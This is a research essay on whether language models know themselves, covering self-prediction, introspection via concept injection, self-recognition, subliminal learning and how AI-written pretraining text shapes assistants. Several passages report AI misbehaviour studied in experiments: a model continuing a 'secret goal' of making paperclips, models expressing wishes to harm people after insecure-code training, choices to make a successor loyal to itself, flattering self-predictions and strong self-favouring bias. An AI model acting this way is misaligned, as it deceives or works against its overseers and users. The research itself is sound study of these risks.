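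Finished models process their own writing differently from other models' writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) had five assistants respond to the same 20 prompts, then gave each assistant all five sets of responses and measured its entropy, or how uncertain its predictions were on average. Every assistant was least uncertain on its own responses. In a comparison across model sizes, the effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in those with about 70 billion.

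This needn't involve a self-model. A model's own responses mostly consist of continuations it finds likely, while another model's responses put it in contexts where it is less sure what comes next. All five models had been through post-training, so the result also doesn't show what pretraining rewards.

A model can sometimes describe its own behavior without having been rewarded for doing so. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its answers with randomly chosen words. Afterwards, the model could often say what its first word was likely to be, although it had never been trained to answer questions about this. The researchers made the task easier by restricting its replies to the 50 possible words. Their explanation is only that the model had learned to connect each question with a word, and produced that word again when asked about its own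 answer.

### Kind, family and individual

"Knowing itself" can mean at least three things. A model may have correct information about its kind (it is a language model), its family (for example, it is one of Anthropic's Claude models), or itself as an individual (it is a particular version with particular habits).

| Level | Example of a mistake | Text that could teach it during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
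| Kind | OLMo 2 describing a walk by the river in its own diary | Text by or about any language model |
| Family | Kimi K2.5 calling itself Claude | Text by or about earlier models of the same family |
| Individual | GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3.5 | Almost none, since the model has not written anything yet |

A model that misidentifies itself can be right at one of these levels and wrong at another. When Kimi K2.5 introduces itself as Claude, it is right that it is an AI assistant but wrong about which one. GPT-4 was right about its family when it called itself GPT-3.5, but wrong about the version.

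Predicting AI-generated text, as far as it rewards self-knowledge at all, mostly rewards a model for knowing what language models have in common. Nearly all of them share limitations such as not seeing letters, so information about those limitations helps predict text from any family. Information about one family helps only with that family's text, and the amount of that text varies by company. In 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT probably wrote more of the AI-generated text on the web than any other chatbot. If the argument were right about families, a self-model would have helped OpenAI's next models the most, and knowing their own family would have barely helped models from a new company. Learning about ChatGPT would have helped those models more, which may be part of the reason some of them use its name.

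A model's correct answer about what kind of system it is isn't strong evidence of a self-model either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a case where someone prompted GPT-3.5 to output the source code at its own web address. It invented code that called a large language model with properties similar to its own. The paper attributes this to training data that contained enough about OpenAI for GPT-3.5 to infer what a model hosted there would plausibly be like. GPT-3.5 could have got this right from general knowledge of the company, without any information about itself.

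Distillation can have the same effect. A student model trained on Claude's answers may learn to say that it is an AI and that its name is Claude. Only the first is true, because the student is also an AI. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their own behaviour, the answers predicted that behaviour no better than the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general". We would expect this result if the answers drew mainly on information about AIs in general.

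## Do models predict themselves better than they predict others?

After fine-tuning for the task, some models predict their own short answers better than other models can. This advantage mostly disappears on questions about their general behaviour. It may come from similarity, since a model is more similar to itself than any other model is. A study that controlled for similarity found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves.

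### Training models to predict their own answers

In the best-known experiment, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They asked for a property because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just complete the sentence. They also asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

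Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The team then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

Such a gain could come entirely from the examples. To test this, the team also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples account for the whole gain, both models should predict the first one equally well.

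| What the models predicted | Model predicting itself | Other model with the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether pushback would change Llama 3.1 70B's answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted its own short answers better than the other model did, so the gap can't simply be due to one model being stronger. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 training examples, at 35.2 percent accuracy. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

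The self-predictions also changed when the model's behaviour changed. The team took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning also changed its answers to other prompts. Without any new training in self-prediction, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

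Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. The network's earlier layers would compute the answer it would give ("Fuji"), and later layers would read off the requested property ("u"). This is also consistent with the models' failures. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. A network can compute a likely next word in one pass through its layers, but not a whole story. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, the training consistently improved performance only on a task about predicting tokens, which resembled the training.

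Self-simulation requires little information about oneself. Suppose each of two models can read off the property of its own answer with probability s, and their answers share that property with probability a. If both simply report what they themselves would do, then, ignoring lucky errors,

accuracy on itself = s

accuracy on the other model = s · a

If s is 0.49 and a is 0.7, a model would predict itself correctly 49 percent of the time and the other model 34 percent of the time, close to Binder's figures. The gap, s · (1 − a), shrinks to zero as the models become more alike. Binder's team deliberately chose models that behaved differently, so we would expect a gap under this simple account.

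### Similar models do just as well

To separate self-knowledge from similarity, researchers need to compare a model with near copies of itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some differed only in their random seed, and others were base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. The team did no fine-tuning, so their test was not a repeat of Binder's.

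It measured each model's view of a pair of sentences in two ways. Take "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The direct measure compares the probabilities the network gives them:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, the researchers ask the model which sentence is better English and compare the probabilities of its two possible replies. If a model can examine its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near copy.

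For every pair of models A and B, the team calculated the correlation between A's replies and B's probabilities. It also calculated how similar the two models' probabilities were. In simplified form, the analysis fits

match(A, B) = constant + b · similarity(A, B) + c · same(A, B)

where "same" is 1 if A and B are one model and 0 otherwise. Both accounts predict that b is positive, but only special access to oneself predicts that c is too.

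The more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of a version with another random seed. Once the analysis adjusted for similarity, pairs of unrelated models even matched slightly better than same-model pairs. This is probably an artifact of fitting a straight line rather than a sign that models are worse at judging themselves. Greater similarity seems to improve the match mainly among dissimilar models, so the line overestimates the match for identical ones.

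A second experiment, in which models chose which of two words better continues a text, had the same result. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences. Nonsense has no right answer for all the models to agree on, so any knowledge a model has of its own preferences should be easier to detect.

Song's results are the most relevant reply to the claim that AI-generated text rewards a model for knowing itself. The claim assumes that language models resemble each other, and the results support the idea that resemblance helps prediction. But they show no sign that a model also gains by using information specifically about itself. If model A predicts its near copy B as well as it predicts itself, A's ordinary knowledge of language is enough to explain both.

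The test has weaknesses. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The replies were a poor guide even to the model's own probabilities, so a small advantage in predicting itself could be hard to detect. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger closed models might give a different result. And because they didn't fine-tune any models, their results don't show how a near copy of Llama would have done in Binder's experiment. Training another seed of the same model on the same 30,000 examples could test this.

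Several positive results since then lack this control. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its answers help other models predict its behavior. These explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. The advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning that could give them extra information. But explanations by another model from the same family might have worked equally well.

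*Me, Myself, and π* asked models, without any fine-tuning, to predict things like the fifth word of their own response or which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that chance would produce about 2 percent of the time. The other models were frontier and open models, not near copies of the model being predicted.

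The results on its ethical dilemmas have another possible explanation. When GPT-5.2 was asked to predict what it would decide after reasoning, its answers were closer to those decisions than when it answered the dilemmas immediately. The researchers looked for a mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and found that the prediction prompt spread the network's attention over more of the text. They suspect this makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly. If so, the prompt may work by making the model weigh the dilemma more carefully, which wouldn't require any knowledge of the model's own habits.

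*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* compares a model that judges its state from its own text to a patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever. The report is correct, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. The researchers had two GPT and two Gemini models write a sentence and then say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a sentence they had been told to make crazy, and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models judged it.

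### Predicting behaviour across many situations

People usually want to know something broader about a model than its next word, such as how often it will give in when a user wrongly insists that it made a mistake. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict such behaviour in themselves, using nine evaluations that covered areas such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and cheating on tasks. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour in different situations, asked it to predict those rates, and correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

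| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The last column averages many predictions, which cancels out some of their errors and gives it an unfair advantage. A better comparison uses one model's answers at a time. When the models had seen the exact questions, their answers about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. A model with real knowledge of its own tendencies should show a much larger difference.

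It would not if all models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing individual to know. To check this, the study estimated how much of the measurable variation in each evaluation was specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56 percent. Estimates of the share ranged from about 4 percent for which school subjects a model finds hard to about 97 percent for some tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policy. So in some evaluations the models had plenty of individual behaviour to predict, but they mostly failed to predict it.

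The frontier models in the study, which included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no better than smaller models at predicting themselves in particular. Where they improved on smaller models, they improved at predicting AI assistants in general. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the evaluations of harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

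Blandfort and Pawar think the models learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants, and that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. They tested finished assistants, so their data can't establish what pretraining rewards.

They also suggest why their results differ from Binder's. The network computes its answer to a single prompt while reading that prompt, so fine-tuning can teach it to report a property of that answer. A rate over hundreds of situations isn't present in any one pass, so the network would need to have stored the rate as a fact, which normal training doesn't encourage.

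*Would this change your answer?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a task between the two, judging claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Both became much better at it. But when each model trained on the other's behaviour instead, it predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so all of the useful information apparently came from the training examples.

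### Planting a concept in the network

Most of these researchers worked only with the models' outputs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic intervened inside Claude models using a method called concept injection. The method relies on activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

To inject the concept "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when the prompt was "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the numbers for "bread" to its activations while it answered. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning bread and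 then named the concept correctly. Without the rule about order, a model could have noticed that it was writing about bread for no reason and inferred that the thought had been injected.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials with the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey chose that layer and strength after trying many combinations, so the rate might be somewhat lower in a fresh test. The released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The injections did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the result.

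Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of the concept "ocean", the model wrote that it noticed nothing and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had affected the model's output, but the model did not report it.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model more often said it was intentional and invented a reason. This suggests the model checks its reply against its earlier computations, rather than only judging whether the word fits the conversation.

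Other teams have found similar effects in open models, including a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (*Latent Introspection*, 2026). *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model and found no false reports in 30 and 50 control trials. But the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes this as evidence that detecting an injection and naming the concept depend on separate mechanisms.

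It is debatable whether the models notice the injection itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's trials the network was in an unusual state exactly when he had injected something, so a model that detects any unusual state would pass. They added trials in which a strange prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone editing its activations. Four open models frequently reported these as injections, even after being told how to distinguish the two. A general ability to detect unusual situations explains these results well enough. The team could not run the test on the Claude models, so Opus 4.1 might do better.

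Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own activations. In one experiment, the labels measured how strongly a model favored a learned fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Simple classifiers given only two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models at predicting the labels. A predictor could therefore largely work out the labels from the input, without access to the activations.

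Lindsey reserves the word "introspection" for a model's access to its current internal state. He calls what Binder measured self-modelling, or knowledge of how one would respond to a prompt. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this needn't involve any awareness of their own processing. The argument about pretraining is mainly about self-modelling. A network could detect injected concepts with a mechanism that flags unusual activations, without representing how it differs from another chatbot.

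The base models that Lindsey tested provide the most informative result for that argument. They often reported injections that hadn't happened, and none identified real ones more often than it made false reports. If predicting AI-generated text had taught these networks to monitor themselves, signs of this might have appeared before post-training. The evidence is only moderately strong, because base models are generally bad at answering questions. Post-training can also hide such an ability. According to *Latent Introspection*, another team raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent by removing the network's internal signal for refusing requests, but this also raised false reports from 0 to 7.3 percent.

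### Recognising one's own writing

A model that can predict its own habits should be able to identify text it wrote. In tests, accuracy depends heavily on whose writing the model has to distinguish from its own.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries and asked which one they had written. All three found it easiest to distinguish their own summaries from those written by people. When shown a single summary, GPT-4 rarely claimed to have written it, even when it had, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 claimed authorship too often. According to Lindsey's summary, some models did clearly better than chance on a test of this kind in the Situational Awareness Dataset, and others did not.

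A model can distinguish its own text from human text just by recognising AI-generated text. Distinguishing it from other models' text is harder. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that Llama could do this on some datasets, but lost most or all of the ability when the researchers made the texts equally long, because it had largely been relying on length. It could still distinguish its own text from human writing. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports in its review of this work that the model's base version did poorly at self-recognition.

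*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could recognize their own writing among texts by all ten. Each model had written one text in ten, so a model that always denied authorship would be right 90 percent of the time. Most models did worse than that, and they rarely claimed any text as their own. When asked which of the ten had written a text, their accuracy was close to chance.

This near-chance result may no longer hold for naming the author. Desai's team found that the newest Claude models can usually name the developer behind a text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Because they can do this for other companies' models as well as their own, the ability is not evidence that they have special access to themselves.

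Assistants also process their own responses with less uncertainty than other models' responses. *From Simulation to Enaction* tracked this difference during the training of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The base model showed essentially no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Preference training extended it to other positions, and reinforcement learning made it larger.

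The base model showed no difference, which is evidence against a strong effect. If pretraining had taught the network to recognise text by its own kind of system, we might have expected at least a small difference. However, a network could recognise such text without becoming more certain about the next word.

The same paper does find that a base model has one kind of information about itself. When the base version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote text at a low temperature, its uncertainty fell as the text went on. The researchers attribute this to the network tracking how surprising recent words were relative to its own predictions, and becoming more confident when few were surprising. This is probably the best argument that pretraining rewards a network for using information about itself, because how surprising a word is depends on the network's own predictions. But tracking surprise helps with any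 predictable text, such as a standard contract, so a network could learn to do it from a corpus with no AI-generated text.

### Traits that pass between copies

Fine-tuning can also affect a model in ways its training examples don't describe. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Qwen3-8B could predict its own first word after ordinary fine-tuning. This doesn't show that Qwen has special access to itself, because the researchers didn't train a second model on the same examples. That model might also have learned to link each question with a word, and produced that word when asked what Qwen would say.

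Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the method. A teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then writes only sequences of numbers. A student model trains on those numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it is the cat, and may begin an answer with "Purrfect!". Cloud's team found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

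The effect depends on teacher and student sharing a starting model. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the two begin with identical weights, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. Let J(x) describe how the network's output for input x responds to small changes in its weights. On that input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference over many inputs, its weights move in the direction

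g = Σ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply g by Δ:

Δ · g = Σ |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and normally moves it closer, even if every x is a list of numbers. This guarantee no longer holds if the student and teacher start with different weights, because their outputs then also differ for other reasons.

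The student needs no information about itself or about having the same weights as its teacher. So if text from a closely related model affects a network unusually strongly, that alone is not evidence that the network has a self-model.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't meet the condition, because a new network's random starting weights differ from those of the models whose text is in its corpus. Post-training sometimes meets it. For example, R1-Zero and R1 share a base model, so traits could in principle have passed between them when DeepSeek trained R1 on some of R1-Zero's outputs. It is still uncertain how common the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, the effect may be weak or absent when developers train all of a network's weights.

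### A missing pretraining experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the amount or the source of AI-generated text in a pretraining corpus and then measured how well the resulting models predict themselves. The evidence about pretraining therefore comes from base models whose corpora differ in many other ways, and from assistants that had a lot of further training.

A direct test would train several networks from scratch on corpora that are identical except for their AI-generated text, which might make up 0, 5 or 20 percent of the total. Some networks would get text from an earlier model of the same design, and others would get the same amount from a model in a different family. Every corpus would need the same articles about chatbots, since a network can learn a great deal about language models from those. Each corpus would also need at least two training runs with different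 random seeds, to provide the near copies that Binder's experiment lacked.

A network and its near copy would receive the same fine-tuning on the original network's behaviour, and both would then try to predict that behaviour. If AI-generated text rewards a model for knowing about itself in particular, the original should do better than the copy, and its lead should grow with the share of such text. If the benefit comes from similarity, the two should do about equally well in every condition. Small networks would be affordable, but they might not show an effect that larger ones would. Binder found almost no advantage in GPT-3.5, and the difference in how assistants process their own text was absent at about two billion parameters.

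## What follows when a model takes a text to be written by an AI?

When a base model takes a text to be AI-generated, it continues the text as it expects an AI would. This can make its writing blander or less accurate, and some researchers worry that a very strong predictor could imitate an AI with harmful aims. A model trained as an assistant already answers as an AI, so it matters more which AI it takes itself to be. In experiments, telling a model that it was a rival's model shifted most of its preference to that rival.

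### Reading and writing

In pretraining, a network predicts the words of finished documents, and its predictions never enter the text. Even if it gives a wrong word a high probability, its next prediction is still based on the word the author wrote. When someone uses the network to write, software picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. After a few paragraphs, the network has generated most of the text it is continuing.

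This doesn't automatically make the text look more and more AI-generated to the network. Let w be the probability it gives to an AI author, and Q its blend of the two kinds of prediction, as in the earlier mixture formula. A token x changes w to w · P_model(x) / Q(x). If the software draws tokens from Q itself, the average new value is

Σ Q(x) · w · P_model(x) / Q(x) = w · Σ P_model(x) = w

A perfect predictor would therefore sometimes drift into writing like a person and sometimes into writing like an AI, with no tendency either way.

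Sampling settings can create such a tendency. Suppose a base model is continuing a travel post about a hostel and starts with w at 24 percent. At four points, both kinds of author have the same most likely word, but a person would use it with probability 0.4 and an AI with probability 0.8, because AI-generated text is more predictable. If the software always takes the most likely word (a temperature of zero), each of these words doubles the odds of an AI author, and w rises from 24 to 39, 56, 72 and then 83 percent. The post then reaches a sentence where the two kinds of author would write different things.

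| Next sentence | Human author | AI author | Prediction at w = 24% | Prediction at w = 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a bed | 50% | 10% | 40% | 17% |
| A general remark about value for money | 20% | 60% | 30% | 53% |
| Something else | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

At the start of the post, the network would have given the price. Now it makes the general remark instead, which triples the odds that the author is an AI and raises the probability to about 94 percent. These numbers are invented, but *From Simulation to Enaction* found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B did become more certain of its predictions as it wrote at a low temperature.

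Flaws in the network's writing can have the same effect. Hubinger and colleagues argue that recognising a flaw is often easier than avoiding it, as checking the factors of a huge number is easier than finding them. So a network may be able to tell that its own text is AI-generated even if it can't write anything more convincing.

In another of their examples, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote a short article on the future of AI at a temperature of zero. When asked at the end who had written the article, it answered "an AI writer". When the same question was placed at the top instead, it answered "Sophia". This is weak evidence because it is a single sample, the article's subject makes "an AI writer" a likely answer, and post-training may already have taught the model to call itself an AI.

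In the extreme case, the model takes itself to be the author of the text. Any continuation it writes is then a correct prediction, because it is predicting its own output, and the text no longer has to match anything in the outside world. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this problem for commercial reasons, since such a model would be useless.

### Asking a predictor for excellent work

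Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned about people asking a strong predictor for very high-quality work. Their example is a record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the players were almost certainly people, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, high quality becomes evidence that an AI produced the work.

The share of AI-generated text also matters because it sets the odds of an AI author before the network takes quality into account. Suppose an AI is ten times as likely as a person to write something as good as the prompt calls for. If AIs write 5 percent of all the texts, good or bad, the probability that a text of that quality has an AI author is 34 percent. The probability rises to 76 percent if AIs write 24 percent of the texts, and to 91 percent if they write half.

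An AI author isn't necessarily a problem, but it can be if the predictor takes that AI to be deceptive. Suppose a user gives the predictor the title page of a complete solution to AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend), dated next year. Researchers are unlikely to solve the problem that soon, so the predictor might find it more likely that a deceptive AI wrote the document to manipulate its readers, and continue it as that AI would. It wouldn't need examples of such an AI in its training data, or superhuman abilities of its own. Even a person of ordinary intelligence would be a bad source of advice while doing their best to act as a malicious AI.

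Let b be the probability the predictor gives to such an AI already existing, and c the probability that the document would appear without one. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the AI could arrange for any document users might ask for, so the probability that it is behind this one is roughly

b / (b + c)

If b is 1 in 1,000, the result is about 9 percent when c is 1 in 100 and about 91 percent when c is 1 in 10,000, so a request is more dangerous the less probable it is.

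The result depends heavily on the assumption about the AI's behaviour. If a deceptive AI would have only a 1 percent chance of publishing that document, the 91 percent falls back to about 9 percent. The argument also assumes that the predictor reasons about how a document came to exist, and not only about what such documents usually say. GPT-3.5 continued the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" with text saying that no single solution exists, as many real articles with that heading would.

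### Ways to get a human author

The obvious remedy is to name a human author in the prompt, but an AI could have written that name too. When Hubinger and colleagues put "ARC Technical Report" before the same heading (ARC is an alignment research group), the implied author changed GPT-3.5's continuation. The model wrote an introduction that announced a full solution to the problem but didn't provide one.

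A user can instead describe a world where advanced AI is less likely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. The predictor may then expect that nobody built powerful AI afterwards. But this does not lower the probability that a deceptive AI already exists, and an unlikely disaster makes the document less likely to be genuine, which lowers c in the formula above.

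Earlier dates are more promising, since people wrote nearly everything on the web before 2022. A developer could train only on text from that period, but would lose everything written since. The developer could instead train on all the text and prompt the model for a document from the past. The model would have learned from later text how events turned out, so if the prompt contradicts those events, it may treat the document as fiction.

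A date written in a prompt may also have little influence on a model. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making dates more reliable by tagging every training document with its true date and web address. The date a crawler captured a page would be hard to fake, but an address is weaker evidence of a human author because AI-generated text appears even on some .gov pages. A model asked for a page captured in 2019 should also write as people did in 2019, without later knowledge.

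Developers could also remove AI-generated text from the training data, the remaining approach, in the hope that the network learns never to predict an AI author. Or they could keep it and tag each text as "AI" or "human". The tags would hardly reduce prediction loss, as the earlier calculation showed, but they would let users ask for human writing directly.

Both versions require knowing which texts are AI-generated. Developers know this for the synthetic data they make themselves, but for scraped pages they need a detector, and detectors miss some AI-generated text. The table assumes that 24 percent of documents are AI-generated and that the detector wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human-written ones, as Open Pangram did on old English-language pages.

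| Share of AI-generated text the detector catches | AI-generated share of documents tagged "human" |
|---|---|
| 94% (Open Pangram on a small set of texts made with current models) | 1.9% |
| 72% (Open Pangram on a benchmark of mostly 2023-era text) | 8.5% |
| 36% (Open Pangram on fully generated text in other languages) | 17.5% |

Even in the best case, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain about 144 billion AI-generated tokens wrongly tagged "human", if AI-generated documents are as long as the others. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once the training data includes any such text, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits it. The network could instead learn that the "human" tag is usually correct. If an AI were a thousand times as likely as a person to write text as good as the prompt asks for, a "human" tag with an error rate of 1.9 percent would still leave a 95 percent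 probability that the author was an AI.

A detector's errors are unlikely to be random. It mostly misses AI-generated text that reads like human writing, so the "human" tag would include the AI authors that are hardest to tell from people. Even a clean corpus wouldn't solve everything, because an AI could persuade people to write what it wants.

Finally, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that users request only work that a person could plausibly have done, so that a human remains the most likely author. But users would then have to give up the superhuman work that makes a strong predictor attractive.

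### Does post-training override the inference?

Most people use assistants, not base models, and an assistant might no longer infer an author after post-training. Hidden markers also identify the assistant's turns, and its training dialogues present the speaker in those turns as an AI. The assistant therefore doesn't have to work out whether the author is an AI, although the training text may still affect what kind of AI it acts as.

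There is a theoretical reason to expect some of the old predictions to survive. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured as KL divergence. Hubinger and colleagues cite a result by Korbak and colleagues that training of this kind, if it runs to its optimum, works like a Bayesian update of the original predictions:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

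where r(x) is the reward for answer x and β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely before, their rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.2, the better answer becomes about 148 times as likely as the other. The worse one doesn't disappear, and it could win again in a situation where the reward never applied. Real training doesn't always include the penalty or reach the optimum, and Hubinger and colleagues regard it as plausible but uncertain that models trained with human feedback are still predictors in this sense.

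Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the assistant. In one example, they wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that goal. But the opening words already implied a secret goal, so the example doesn't show that Claude would act this way unprompted.

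Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also describe better evidence from fine-tuning experiments. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This broader effect went away when researchers changed the training prompts to request insecure code explicitly. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but only unrequested insecure code suggests a malicious or careless author. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

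*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether pretraining text about AIs still affects a model after post-training. The team trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One got ordinary web data, and another got the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got data that included about 1 percent synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AIs behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model then chose between a harmless and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to itself.

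| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

These results are for base models answering as an AI assistant. All four models then received the same post-training, first fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action in 9 percent of the covered scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary data. So post-training did not override what the model had learned about AIs in pretraining.

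The results in the other direction fit less well, because after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The models were also small, and their post-training didn't include the kind of reinforcement learning that leading companies now use heavily.

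The experiment varied how synthetic documents portrayed AIs. The base model trained on one set of documents made harmful choices 51 percent of the time, and the one trained on the other did so 9 percent of the time. Language models wrote both sets, in about the same quantity, so the difference must come from the portrayal. This suggests that the share of AI-generated text in the corpus may affect an assistant's behaviour less than what that text says about AIs.

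### A rival's name

A name is one way to tell an assistant what kind of AI it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested whether the name also changes what a model favours. Each model received a list of 16 words, half positive (such as "love" and "peace") and half negative (such as "hate" and "war"), and had to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. Its score is the share of words it assigned in its own favour, so 50 percent means no preference.

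On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured themselves, with scores from 87 to 98 percent. Through OpenAI's API, where no system prompt supplied a name, GPT-4o showed no clear preference, scoring 51 percent against Claude and 53 percent against Gemini. The researchers then added one line to the system prompt that gave the model either its true name or the rival's, and ran 240 separate queries for each condition.

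| Model tested | Names compared | Score when told its true name | Score when told it was the rival | Difference (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT and Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT and Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini and GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |
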